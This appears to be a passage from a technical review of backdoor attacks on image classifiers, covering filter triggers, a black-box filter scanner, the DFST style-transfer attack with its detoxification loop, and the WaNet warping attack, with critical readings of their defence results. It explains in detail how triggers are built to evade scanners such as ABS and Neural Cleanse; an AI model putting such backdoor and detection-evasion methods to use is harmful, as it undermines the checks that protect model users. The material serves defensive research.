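In *BEAGLE*, Cheng and colleagues describe Nashville as a filter that simply changes the values in a channel, a change that a linear rule can represent. They doubt that a linear rule can represent every filter.

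The Toaster filter gives the centre of a picture a warm, burnt look and darkens the edges, so a rule that ignores position cannot reproduce it exactly. If the filter multiplies brightness by 1.3 in the centre and by 0.6 in the corners, a grey pixel of 100 becomes 130 in the centre and 60 in a corner. The rule has to give both pixels the same value, and the best compromise, 95, is wrong by 35 levels in both places. The window statistics do not help, because in a plain grey area the largest, smallest and average values are also the same in the centre and the corner.

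As with Neural Cleanse, though, ABS may need only a rough approximation of the trigger. If the model has learned Toaster's warm tint but ignores the dark edges, a linear tint could activate the backdoor. Whether ABS fails therefore depends on what the model learned in training. In the *BEAGLE* tests, the filter version of ABS classified 90% of models correctly for Nashville and 60% for Toaster, where guessing would give 50%. The dark edges could explain the lower accuracy for Toaster, but that filter may also use tone curves that no linear rule can reproduce.

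### Trying known filters one by one

A defender who has a list of likely filters can skip the inversion and apply each one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, built a scanner this way for the third TrojAI round. The scanner needs the model's output scores on images the defender chooses, but not the model's weights.

The scanner first looks for polygon triggers by pasting squares of various sizes and random colours onto clean images. If it finds nothing, it applies each of the five TrojAI filters to the clean images, one class at a time, and counts how often the model confidently changes its label. If the count for a class reaches a limit, the scanner flags the model. Working class by class lets it catch a filter that affects only one class. It can also handle position-dependent effects, because it runs the real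 Toaster filter instead of an approximation. The filter stage takes little compute: with 25 classes and 20 images of each, five filters need at most 2,500 runs of the model.

The order of the two stages matters because polygons sometimes activated filter backdoors, but filters never activated polygon backdoors. Some models trained on a filter had evidently learned a feature that a coloured square could also produce.

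The method had an AUC of 0.933 on filter backdoors alone. The table compares it with ABS on 288 models with both kinds of trigger. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong verdicts, so a lower value is better.

| Scanner | Access to the model | AUC | Cross-entropy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs only | 0.903 | 0.318 ± 0.075 |
| ABS | Weights and outputs | 0.910 | 0.355 ± 0.072 |

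Zhang and colleagues conclude from their method's lower cross-entropy that it is better than ABS. The difference is 0.037, about half of either margin of error, so the results do not show that either scanner is better. Matching ABS without access to the weights is still a good result. The scan took about 21 minutes per model on average.

Most of the errors were false positives, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the clean models had natural backdoors. The counting rule may also cause false positives. They describe checking whether one filter moves images of one class to one target label, but their printed algorithm adds up confident wrong labels across all five filters and all wrong classes. A clean model that makes scattered mistakes on heavily filtered images could therefore reach the limit without favouring any label.

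The larger limitation is that the scanner needs a list of candidate filters. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender has this list, and they tested the scanner with the same five filters that the competition organisers had used to plant the backdoors. An attacker outside a competition can change a filter's strength, combine two filters or write a new one. The scanner would then work only if a filter on the list also triggered the backdoor, which these experiments did not test. ABS needs no list, but it works only for filters that its linear rule can approximate.

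## The DFST attack: a learned image style as the trigger

DFST, short for Deep Feature Space Trojan, replaces the photo filter with a neural network that has learned a style from photographs. Cheng and colleagues found that a complicated trigger could still produce a simple backdoor, so they added detoxification. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ABS, one of the scanners their attack was meant to evade.

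### The trigger generator

The network that applies the trigger comes from CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another. Many earlier methods learned from pairs of pictures showing the same scene in both styles, which are difficult or impossible to collect. CycleGAN, introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017), needs only two separate collections, such as landscape photographs and Monet paintings.

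For DFST, collection A is a 10% sample of each class in the classifier's training set. Collection B is 250 photographs from the sunrise class of a public weather dataset, although the paper usually calls the style "sunset". Training produces two generators, G from A to B and F from B to A, and two discriminators. The discriminator D_B estimates the probability that an image is a real one from B, and D_A does the same for A. After training, the attacker needs only G.

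The adversarial loss for G is

L_GAN = E_b[log D_B(b)] + E_a[log(1 − D_B(G(a)))]

where a and b are pictures from the two collections and E is an average over them. Training adjusts D_B to raise this value and G to lower it. If D_B gives a repainted picture a 10% probability of being a genuine sunset, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. At a probability of 90% it is log 0.1, or about −2.3. G therefore lowers the loss by producing pictures that D_B cannot tell from real sunsets. F and D_A have a matching loss.

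Nothing in this loss ties the output to the input. Zhu and colleagues point out that a generator could match its inputs to sunset pictures at random and still satisfy it. In practice, they found, training on this loss alone often led to a generator that returned the same picture for every input. Neither result would suit an attacker who wants a repainted stop sign to remain a stop sign. The cycle-consistency loss supplies the missing link:

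L_cyc = E_a‖F(G(a)) − a‖₁ + E_b‖G(F(b)) − b‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. A picture that goes to the other style and back should return unchanged, so G has to preserve enough of the original for F to reconstruct it. Cheng and colleagues add an identity loss:

L_id = E_b‖G(b) − b‖₁ + E_a‖F(a) − a‖₁

The identity loss penalises G for altering a picture that already has the sunset style, which discourages changes the style does not require. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses, the cycle-consistency loss (usually weighted by 10) and the identity loss (usually weighted by 1).

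The attacker's secret is thus a network instead of a pattern. Anyone who sees one image with a patch trigger can copy the patch onto other images, but DFST changes each picture differently, so the attacker has to run every new image through G. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a defender might have to reconstruct the generator from the classifier to confirm a backdoor.

The secrecy is limited because the style photographs are public. Another person could train a second generator on them, and the paper does not test whether that generator's pictures would also activate the backdoor. It also does not test ordinary photographs taken at sunset, which could activate the backdoor by accident, as filtered photographs can in the filter attack.

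### The tint that plain poisoning leaves behind

The attack on the classifier begins by poisoning the training set as in *BadNets*, but with repainted images instead of patched ones. Cheng and colleagues repainted 100 images per class in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which is 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set and about 11% of the GTSRB one. They also repainted 10% of the images in a face dataset cut down to 20 people and 5% of those in a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

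This gives a high ASR, but the classifier learns only the purplish tint that comes with the style. Responding to the tint already makes the training error low, so further training does little to teach the classifier the rest of the style. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by giving clean images a simple purplish tint, which caused the same misclassification as the full style. ABS could detect this backdoor because a tint is close to a linear colour rule.

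### Detoxification as a loop

Detoxification removes the shortcut by training the classifier on correctly labeled tinted images. The attacker first has to find the shortcut by inverting a trigger from their own model.

The loop starts with a search for compromised neurons. The attacker runs clean images and their repainted versions through the classifier and compares each neuron's activation, v. A neuron counts as compromised if it passes two tests:

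v(repainted) − v(clean) > λ · v_max

v(repainted) − v(clean) > γ · v(clean)

Here v_max is the largest activation in the same layer on the clean images, and λ and γ are thresholds that the attacker sets. Suppose λ is 0.1, γ is 1 and v_max is 50. A neuron that rises from 2 to 12 passes both tests. One that rises from 0.1 to 1 fails the first despite the tenfold increase, because a rise of 0.9 is negligible in that layer. In convolutional layers, the method treats each channel as one neuron and adds up its values. The attacker can find these neurons by comparing clean and triggered images directly, whereas ABS has to look for them without any triggered images.

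The attacker then trains a second image-altering network, the feature injector. It is a small U-Net, a type of network that compresses an image and rebuilds it at full size. It turns a clean image i into an altered image i′, and its training minimises

−w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ − w₃ · f₃ + w₄ · f₄

The w's are fixed weights, and the four terms have different jobs:

- f₁ is the compromised neuron's activation on i′. Its minus sign means that training raises the activation.
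- f₂ is the change in the activations of the other neurons in the layer. Keeping it small isolates the feature to which this particular neuron responds.
- f₃ is the SSIM similarity between i and i′, which keeps the picture recognisable. Cheng and colleagues avoid pixel distances here because a change of style gives a large distance even when two pictures look alike.
- f₄ is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives i′ the target label. It ensures that the feature activates the backdoor as well as the neuron.

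The paper describes f₂ as a difference to minimise, but the formula doesn't take the absolute value of that difference. As printed, it would reward the injector for lowering the other activations instead of keeping them unchanged.

Next, the attacker applies the trained injector to clean training images, adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, and retrains the classifier. On CIFAR-10, each round adds 50 images per class. After one round, the set contains 1,000 images in the full sunset style, all with the target label, and 500 with only the simple feature, of which only the 50 from the target class have that label. If the simple feature is the tint, 70% of the images with the tint (1,050 of 1,500) now have the target label, compared with all of those in the full style. The classifier can reduce its error further only by learning something that distinguishes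 the full style from the tint alone.

That something may be another shortcut, so the loop repeats. In the paper's example, the injector produced mainly colour filters in the first two rounds and a subtler, more complex change in the third. The loop stops when the injector's training no longer reaches a low loss, or when the attacker runs out of computing time.

How far detoxification can go depends on the injector, because anything too complicated for the injector to reproduce stays in the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues made the injector slightly simpler than the trigger generator. A much stronger injector might reproduce the whole sunset style, and the attacker would then be adding sunset images with correct labels, which would train the model to remove the backdoor.

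Cheng and colleagues trained an injector separately for each compromised neuron to see whether the loop changed the classifier internally. In a VGG network trained on GTSRB, the number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, especially in the early layers, and the number that yielded a working trigger on their own fell faster. Cheng and colleagues infer that the remaining neurons represent the trigger jointly, so optimising for any one of them fails. The paper shows the counts for this network only and describes those for the other five small-image models as similar.

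Elsewhere, the paper describes detoxification as spreading the trigger over a larger set of neurons. This is compatible with the falling counts, because a neuron that responds only slightly to the trigger no longer passes the two tests.

### Tests on nine classifiers

The table gives the results for all nine classifiers. The accuracy and ASR figures come from the initial poisoning, before any detoxification. The ABS column gives the number of neurons from which the scanner could recover a trigger.

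| Images | Network | Clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | ASR | Neural Cleanse index | ABS before detoxification | ABS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.4%, 91.6% | 97.8% | 1.63 | Flagged (1) | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.5%, 93.0% | 98.0% | 1.85 | Flagged (4) | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.8%, 92.2% | 98.5% | 1.79 | Flagged (2) | Missed |
| GTSRB | NiN | 96.3%, 96.7% | 99.7% | 1.85 | Flagged (3) | Missed |
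| GTSRB | VGG | 97.3%, 96.6% | 98.9% | 1.53 | Flagged (5) | Missed |
| GTSRB | ResNet32 | 96.7%, 96.9% | 99.9% | 1.92 | Missed | Missed |
| Faces | VGG | 83.1%, 80.7% | 85.2% | 1.44 | Missed | Missed |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 81.9%, 79.4% | 92.0% | 1.80 | Missed | Missed |
| ImageNet subset | ResNet101 | 91.2%, 90.4% | 99.0% | 1.31 | Missed | Missed |

The attack was weakest on the two face models, where it also lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. Cheng and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as very small, which fits the other seven models better. They used 200 test images for each application, so differences of a point or two mean little.

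Detoxification modestly reduced clean accuracy. The paper plots accuracy during the loop, and the starting figures in its robustness tests give the results after detoxification for six of the models. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.9% for NiN and 90.0% for the ResNet, about two points lower than after poisoning. The other four models lost less than half a point, and the ASR of all six was still between 97.0% and 99.9%.

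More recent work has reproduced the high ASR. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained DFST backdoors into ResNet18 models on four image datasets. The ASR was 99.5–100% in every case, including when they poisoned only 0.3% of the training set. At that rate on Imagenette, a small ImageNet subset, DFST reached 99.7%, compared with 86.7% for *BadNets* and 61.0% for WaNet.

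The original attack took roughly six to nine hours per model on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Training the CycleGAN took about five hours, poisoning took 15 to 90 minutes, and detoxification took 1 to 2.5 hours. The CycleGAN trains only on images, so an attacker could reuse one generator for several classifiers of the same kind of image.

Newer versions of DFST avoid most of the work of training a style-transfer network by using a ready-made one and blending its output with the original picture. They also run a simplified form of detoxification in every training epoch. Two papers that test "DFST" may therefore use somewhat different triggers.

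### Adversarial training and image changes

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive if a buyer hardened the model with adversarial training. This method alters clean images to raise the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered images with their correct labels. PGD makes the alterations in many small steps, while FGSM makes them in one. Here, PGD changed no pixel by more than 5 brightness levels out of 255.

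They applied both methods to the six detoxified DFST models for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and to models with a patch or a linear filter as the trigger. The table gives each ASR before and after PGD training.

| Images | Network | Patch | Linear filter | DFST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 98.8% → 99.6% | 96.3% → 86.7% | 97.0% → 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 99.9% → 99.9% | 92.8% → 63.3% | 99.9% → 99.0% |
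| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 99.4% → 99.9% | 96.0% → 84.3% | 97.6% → 94.3% |
| GTSRB | NiN | 100% → 100% | 99.4% → 42.4% | 98.8% → 98.1% |
| GTSRB | VGG | 100% → 100% | 99.3% → 43.9% | 98.7% → 97.1% |
| GTSRB | ResNet | 100% → 100% | 99.2% → 41.6% | 98.0% → 98.5% |

FGSM training had less effect on the filter attack, whose ASR stayed above 95% on GTSRB and between 84% and 91% on CIFAR-10. DFST's ASR never fell below 96%.

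DFST was clearly more durable than the linear filter in these tests, but an ordinary patch survived PGD adversarial training even better. Surviving this training therefore doesn't show that an attack is especially advanced. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the filter models had learned fragile features. One possible reason is that PGD can shift a picture's colours slightly, so the training may teach the classifier to ignore small colour changes.

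The comparison also leaves the role of detoxification unclear, because DFST had both a more complex trigger and this extra training, while the filter attack had neither. Testing DFST without detoxification, or the filter attack with it, would have separated their effects.

Adversarial training was not designed to remove backdoors, and the paper does not test fine-pruning or any other method designed to do so. Tao and colleagues later used a purpose-built repair method to cut the average attack success rate of six pervasive attacks to 1.94%.

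A separate set of tests changed the triggered images instead of the model. On GTSRB, changing the brightness, saturation or contrast by 20% left the ASR at 97% or more for both networks tested, which suggests that the detoxified models did not depend on an exact colour. Other transformations did lower the ResNet's ASR in Cheng and colleagues' own figures, although they conclude that none did. It dropped from 99% to 88% when they shrank the images by four pixels and padded them at random, and to 86% and 71% in two tests with added noise. The harsher noise also reduced accuracy on clean images from 92% to 65%, so a defender could hardly use that much noise.

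They also tried randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. With a VGG network on GTSRB, the attack succeeded on 93–100% of DFST images, depending on the amount of noise. The patch succeeded on 90–100%, so DFST did not clearly outperform it on this test either.

### What the scanner results can support

In their 2021 overview, Guo and colleagues describe DFST as robust to most defences. The original paper tested DFST against three scanners, and each result is weaker evidence of robustness than that description implies.

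ABS is the most informative case because Cheng and colleagues ran it both before and after detoxification. It detected the backdoor in five models before detoxification but missed it afterward. On the other four, including all three with high-resolution images, ABS failed even before detoxification, so those results are no evidence that detoxification helps.

Even the five successes were largely predictable. The feature injector's loss is nearly the same as the one Liu and colleagues use in ABS, but it drops the penalty on mask size and adds a direct reward for reaching the target label. The injector is also a whole network instead of a linear rule, which makes its search more flexible. Detoxification is meant to continue until this search fails, and if it fails for every compromised neuron, the narrower search in ABS is unlikely to succeed.

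The result still has value because a real attacker can download a published scanner and train against it, and a scanner that fails under those conditions offers weak protection. Liu and colleagues had warned that more advanced attacks might break their assumption that one neuron is enough, and DFST exploited that limitation. But DFST was not trained against a scanner that relies on different assumptions, so its success against ABS is little evidence of how it would do against one.

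All nine Neural Cleanse indices were below the threshold of 2, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the size of the trigger. They do not report indices from before the detoxification loop, so there is no evidence that it contributed. They also give no indices for clean versions of the same models, which would have shown whether 1.92 is unusually high.

The third scanner, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), trains a set of artificial images to which clean and backdoored models respond differently. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 1,000 models from the first TrojAI round, where it reached 95% accuracy, but it then missed all three DFST models they tested. The TrojAI round had only polygon triggers, so ULP's training included no whole-image triggers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say that producing enough DFST models to train ULP properly would have taken too many resources.

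DFST was designed to resist one kind of defence. Xu and Koffas (2025) examined 12 attacks and 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* and concluded that this is typical of backdoor attacks.

Later scanners did change the assumptions. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) cites DFST as an attack that breaks the usual limit on trigger size. Its method searches for the trigger with a U-Net, as the feature injector does, but looks for a group of neurons that respond together. Detoxification targets single neurons, so it may not defeat this search and might even push the backdoor into such a group. The paper's experiments did not include DFST.

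The measurements by Tajalli and colleagues give some idea of what a different defence could use. One of their scores is high when individual channels in the last convolutional layer both respond strongly to the trigger and strongly influence later layers. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DFST scored 3.70 and BadNets 16.2. DFST's low score is not necessarily due to detoxification, because the Blended attack, which has no detoxification step, scored 3.68. The score divides a channel's response by the response of a clean model to the same images, so a trigger that changes the picture a lot can score low for that reason alone.

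In the same models, the internal features of triggered and clean images were well separated. Tajalli and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. DFST scored 0.519, the highest of the nine attacks they measured at that poisoning rate. The backdoor can thus be hard to find through any single neuron even when the triggered images are easy to separate as a group. However, a defender needs some triggered images to use that separation directly.

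## The WaNet attack: a slight warp of the image as the trigger

SIG, the filter attack and DFST all recolour the image. WaNet, short for warping-based poisoned networks, instead shifts the picture's existing content by tiny distances, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched slightly in places. Nguyen and Tran chose a warp because people readily notice additions to a picture, such as stripes or a patch, but are bad at noticing small geometric changes, which neural networks detect well.

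The warp is elastic, meaning it moves different parts of the picture in different directions. Nguyen and Tran decided against rotation, scaling and changes of perspective because photographs of the same scene from different viewpoints already differ in those ways. With such a trigger, an ordinary photograph could activate the backdoor by accident, as a filtered one can in the filter attack.

### Building the warping field

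The attacker creates a single warping field, M, and applies it to every image. M contains two numbers for each pixel, a horizontal shift and a vertical one. To make it, the attacker lays a k by k grid of control points evenly over the image, draws two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, and computes

P = s · R / mean(|R|)

where R is the set of random numbers and s is the strength of the warp. Dividing by the mean absolute value removes the luck of the draw, so the shifts in P always have an average size of exactly s. The full field is then

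M = clip(upsample(P))

The upsampling step uses bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the control points and gives every pixel its own shift. Nguyen and Tran took the idea of control points from thin-plate splines, a standard technique for bending images, but their points form a regular grid, so they could use a simpler interpolation. Clipping keeps the shifts from pointing outside the image, since that would leave suspicious black areas at the edges.

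The main experiments use s = 0.5 and k = 4, so 32 random numbers determine the whole field. Their values hardly affect the ASR. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random field, and the ASR was 99.40% with a spread of ±0.21 points.

To apply the field, the attacker works backwards from the new image. For the pixel at column u and row v, M gives a horizontal shift a and a vertical shift b, and the new value is

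x′(u, v) = x(u + a, v + b)

The location on the right usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones.

### How far the content moves

The paper's description suggests that s is a distance in pixels, since the method adds M to a grid of pixel positions and only then rescales the result. The public code uses a different unit. The WaNet training script in *FeatureRE* (2022), the software released with *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, first puts the pixel positions on a scale from −1 to 1 and then adds the shifts divided by the image height H. That scale has a length of 2 and spans H − 1 pixel widths, so a value of s corresponds to

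s · (H − 1) / (2H) pixels

which is about half of s. On a CIFAR-10 image, where H is 32, a strength of 0.5 gives an average shift at the control points of 0.24 pixels in each direction, rather than half a pixel.

Suppose the mean absolute value of the 32 random numbers is 0.5 and that one control point drew 0.6 and −0.4. Dividing by the mean gives 1.2 and −0.8, and multiplying by s brings them back to 0.6 and −0.4. Suppose also that upsampling gives the same values to the nearby pixel at column 10, row 10. Its shifts are then 0.29 pixels to the right and 0.19 pixels up, so its new value comes from column 10.29 and row 9.81 of the original. With invented brightness values for the four nearest pixels, the average works out as follows:

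| Original pixel | Brightness | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 10, row 10 | 100 | 0.71 × 0.81 | 57.5 |
| Column 11, row 10 | 140 | 0.29 × 0.81 | 32.9 |
| Column 10, row 9 | 80 | 0.71 × 0.19 | 10.8 |
| Column 11, row 9 | 120 | 0.29 × 0.19 | 6.6 |

The pixel changes from 100 to about 108. In a plain area, where the four pixels have the same brightness, the warp would change nothing. The warp therefore alters the image most along edges and in fine texture, and its effects differ from image to image even though M stays the same.

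### The three training modes

WaNet handles each training image x, with correct label y, in one of three ways:

- In clean mode, with probability 1 − ρₐ − ρₙ, the image and its label stay as they are.
- In attack mode, with probability ρₐ, the model trains on W(x, M) with the label c(y), where W applies the warp and c gives the attacker's label.
- In noise mode, with probability ρₙ, the model trains on W(x, M + N) with the correct label y.

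N is a fresh set of random shifts, one pair for every pixel. The paper's formula and public code draw these shifts uniformly between −1 and 1, although its text calls the noise Gaussian. Their average size is 0.5 in the units of s, the same as the trigger's average shift at the control points. Unlike the trigger's shifts, they vary independently from pixel to pixel, so they jitter the image instead of bending it.

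Nguyen and Tran set ρₐ to 0.1 and ρₙ to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, each pass through the 50,000 training images includes about 5,000 with the trigger, 10,000 with a jittered version of it and 35,000 unwarped. The public training code selects these images again in every batch, and BackdoorBench's *attack.Wanet* also defines the poisoning rate and the share of noise images per batch. The same photograph can therefore appear unwarped with its correct label in one pass and warped with the false label in the next.

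### Why the noise mode matters

Without the noise mode, the attack still works and clean accuracy is about the same, but the model learns pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. To show these artefacts, Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on three CIFAR-10 models and looked at the pattern it found for the label "airplane". The clean model's pattern had an airplane-like shape and was large enough to overwrite the content of any picture. The pattern for a WaNet model trained without the noise mode was a much smaller set of scattered points, and Neural Cleanse flagged that model. The pattern for a WaNet model trained with the noise mode looked much like the clean model's.

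They found the same difference on MNIST and GTSRB, and with a second target label. They left out the CelebA patterns because even those for clean models were too sparse and small to interpret.

The paper does not identify the artefacts. One possible source is interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels and so blurs the image slightly, with the strongest blur in the same places in every triggered image. Images in noise mode probably contain many of the same artefacts, because they are resampled the same way with nearly the same field. Two thirds of the warped images in training have correct labels, so a model that treated every resampled image as triggered would make many errors.

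Detoxification in DFST relies on the same principle, but WaNet's attacker guesses the shortcut in advance instead of searching for it. This takes far less computation but covers only one kind of shortcut.

WaNet's training does not guarantee that only the chosen warp can activate the backdoor, although Wu and colleagues describe it as doing so. The only wrong warps used in training are jittered copies of M, so a model could do well in training by responding to any smooth warp and ignoring rough ones. The published noise test would not reveal this, because the public code tests the model with the same kind of jittered copies. A better test would use a second smooth field, made with the same k and s but different random numbers.

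### Accuracy and attack success

The table gives results for both versions of the attack, in percent. The noise columns show how often the model correctly labeled images with a jittered warp.

| Images | All-to-one: clean | ASR | Noise | All-to-all: clean | ASR | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 | 99.44 | 95.90 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 | 94.43 | 93.36 | 91.47 |
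| GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 | 99.39 | 98.31 | 98.96 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 | 78.73 | 78.58 | 76.12 |

Nguyen and Tran write that the models classify clean images like any benign model, but their results table has no unattacked models, so it does not show how much the backdoor lowers accuracy. The reported figures also have small inconsistencies. The text gives CelebA's clean accuracy as 79.77%, and the page that accompanies the released code lists an ASR of 99.33% for GTSRB instead of 98.78%.

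The public evaluation code includes test images that already belong to the target class when it calculates the ASR. This inflates the all-to-one figures, but only slightly when the rate is so high. On CIFAR-10, leaving those images out would lower the ASR from 99.55% to no less than 99.5%.

The all-to-all attack has a lower ASR, down to 78.58% on CelebA. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the target label varying from input to input. To turn a 3 into a 4, the model still has to recognise the 3, so its clean accuracy roughly limits the ASR. On CelebA, the ASR is only 0.15 points below clean accuracy, the smallest gap of the four datasets. The largest gap is 3.5 points, on MNIST.

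On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran also varied k and s. When either was small, the ASR fell because the warped images were nearly identical to clean ones. Their false labels then acted like ordinary label noise, which had little effect on the model because they made up only 10% of the data. As k or s grew, the ASR rose and levelled off near 100%, while clean accuracy and noise accuracy barely changed. An attacker therefore wants the smallest values that still work. Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75, and in a study with 40 participants it was harder to spot than earlier triggers.

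### Photographs of a screen

Nguyen and Tran tested whether such a slight warp would still work as a trigger when photographed. They displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 48 of the 50 warped ones (96%). With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR runs from about 86% to above 99%.

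*WaNet* presents this as evidence that the attack is a practical threat in the physical world. It shows that the backdoor can survive a change of resolution, the texture of a screen and the camera's processing. One likely reason is that the training included random cropping and rotation, so the model had learned to recognise the warp in altered images. But a computer had applied the warp before the picture reached the screen. To fool a car's camera, an attacker would have to bend a real traffic sign, or print a warped one, in a way that matched M from the camera's position. The experiment did not test that, whereas the sticker in *BadNets* worked on a real stop sign.

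### The authors' tests against defences

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP on models for all four datasets. They also examined the models with Grad-CAM, a visualisation tool, and checked for spectral signatures on CIFAR-10. None of the five methods exposed or removed the backdoor.

**Neural Cleanse** gave the WaNet models an anomaly index below the threshold of 2 on every dataset, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the index was even lower than the clean model's. Nguyen and Tran's explanation is that WaNet warps the image instead of blending a patch into it. That can only be part of the reason, because their models without the noise mode used the same warp and were detected. The exact scores deserve little weight, because Nguyen and Tran warn in their code's instructions that Neural Cleanse is unstable and its index can vary from run to run.

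Nguyen and Tran tested the first step of fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images. As they deleted neurons, clean accuracy was never considerably higher than the attack success rate (ASR), so no amount of pruning disabled the backdoor while keeping the model accurate. This suggests that the backdoor uses neurons the model also needs for ordinary images. They report no results for the second step, retraining, which is meant for exactly this case.

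STRIP failed to detect WaNet because the entropy of the predictions was in a similar range for WaNet and clean models. When STRIP blends the input with another image, a patch often remains recognisable, but a warp is hidden by the unwarped edges of the other image. Blending therefore disables the WaNet trigger, and the predictions vary as they would for a clean input.

**Grad-CAM** produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. With a patch trigger, the map often has a bright spot on the patch. The maps for WaNet looked like those of clean models, because the evidence for the target label is spread over the whole picture. Many other pervasive triggers should have the same effect, so the result is probably not specific to warping. It also comes from inspecting example maps, without a measured detection rate.

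Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet against the spectral signatures defence by repeating an experiment from the defence's original paper with 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images. The scores of the two groups overlapped completely, so the defence could not have separated them. They suggest that earlier attacks left a signature because a few backdoor neurons dominated the features, and that WaNet has no such neurons. They base this on the pruning results and did not test it directly.

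The all-to-all models also passed the tests with Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP.

These results support the fairly narrow conclusion that WaNet evaded several well-known defences as the authors ran them. In the paper's introduction, the authors make the much broader claim that "none of existing algorithms can recognize or mitigate our backdoor". Their review describes nine defences for finished models or their inputs, but they ran only three of these. They did not run ABS, Universal Litmus Patterns or mode connectivity, a repair method they describe as effective. Later repair experiments contradict the claim that nothing can mitigate the backdoor.

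### WaNet without control of the training

Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who runs the training, but *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) points out that WaNet changes only the training images and labels, not the loss, the schedule or the network. Someone who only supplies data could therefore attempt the attack by preparing the triggered and noise images in advance. The altered images are then fixed rather than chosen anew for each batch, but this made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned data gave an ASR of 98.64% and a clean accuracy of 94.29% with the original k, s and noise rate.

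On larger images, the original settings failed. The next experiments used 38,939 ImageNet photographs in 30 classes, resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Grid size k | Strength s | Noise mode | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | No | 6.87% |
| 32 | 1 | No | 14.98% |
| 128 | 1 | No | 91.69% |
| 224 | 1 | No | 96.22% |
| 224 | 0.4 | No | 80.06% |
| 224 | 1 | Yes | 31.72% |

The unit of s helps to explain the failure at k = 4. Because the code divides the shifts by the image height, a strength of 1 moves the content by about half a pixel whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide. Relative to image size, that shift is seven times smaller in the larger image. The control points there are also about 74 pixels apart instead of 10, so neighbouring pixels move almost together and the local distortion nearly disappears.

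Setting k to 224 restores the attack but changes the trigger. With one control point per pixel, upsampling no longer smooths the warp, and each pixel gets its own random shift. This produces a fixed jitter without the smoothness that Nguyen and Tran considered necessary for a natural-looking image. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), a study of data poisoning in image generators, also set the grid size to the image size and s to 1 to make WaNet suit its two datasets. Results for "WaNet" on large images may therefore reflect this jitter rather than the elastic warp.

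The change in the trigger may also be why the noise mode did so much damage. On small images, the trigger is smooth and the noise is rough, so the model can tell a triggered image from a noise image by the kind of distortion. With k = 224, both are rough. A noise image then contains the whole trigger plus extra jitter that is half as large on average. Since the noise image has the correct label, the model has to learn different labels for two very similar distortions.

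*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* therefore left the noise mode out on ImageNet, and used the same settings on face photographs, where the ASR was 98.75%. Leaving it out had exposed the backdoor to Neural Cleanse in the original experiments, but did not help the defender on these larger images. After a repair that retrains the model with the trigger Neural Cleanse has found, the ASR was still 99.32% on ImageNet and 95.09% on the faces. The same repair reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* patch attack to 32.22% on ImageNet and 18.82% on the faces.

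The noise mode also makes the attack harder for someone who can only supply data. The poisoning rate of 10% counts only the triggered images, and with the noise images included, the attacker has to supply 30% of the training set, or 15,000 images on CIFAR-10. High poisoning rates also leave little clean data. At a rate of 50%, the noise images take up another 20%, so only 30% of the data remains unaltered. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which tests a defence for use during training, found that clean accuracy on WaNet-poisoned data dropped once the poisoning rate exceeded 30%.

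Unlike SIG's altered images, WaNet's triggered images have false labels, which could give them away even if the warp were invisible. The attacker's lack of control over image size could also be a problem. In the ImageNet experiments, *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* resized the pictures before adding the trigger. Someone who posts pictures online cannot count on that order, and resizing a picture after the warp blurs or rescales shifts of half a pixel. As a rough indication of the possible effect, one defence in the same tests shrinks each input by 10% and pads it back to its original size, and this cut the jitter trigger's ASR on ImageNet from 96.22% to 3.58%. The smooth warp's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell only from 98.64% to 85.59%. Those models had not trained on resized triggers, so a backdoor learned from resized pictures might be more robust than these figures suggest,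 if the model could still learn it.

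## How visible the four triggers are

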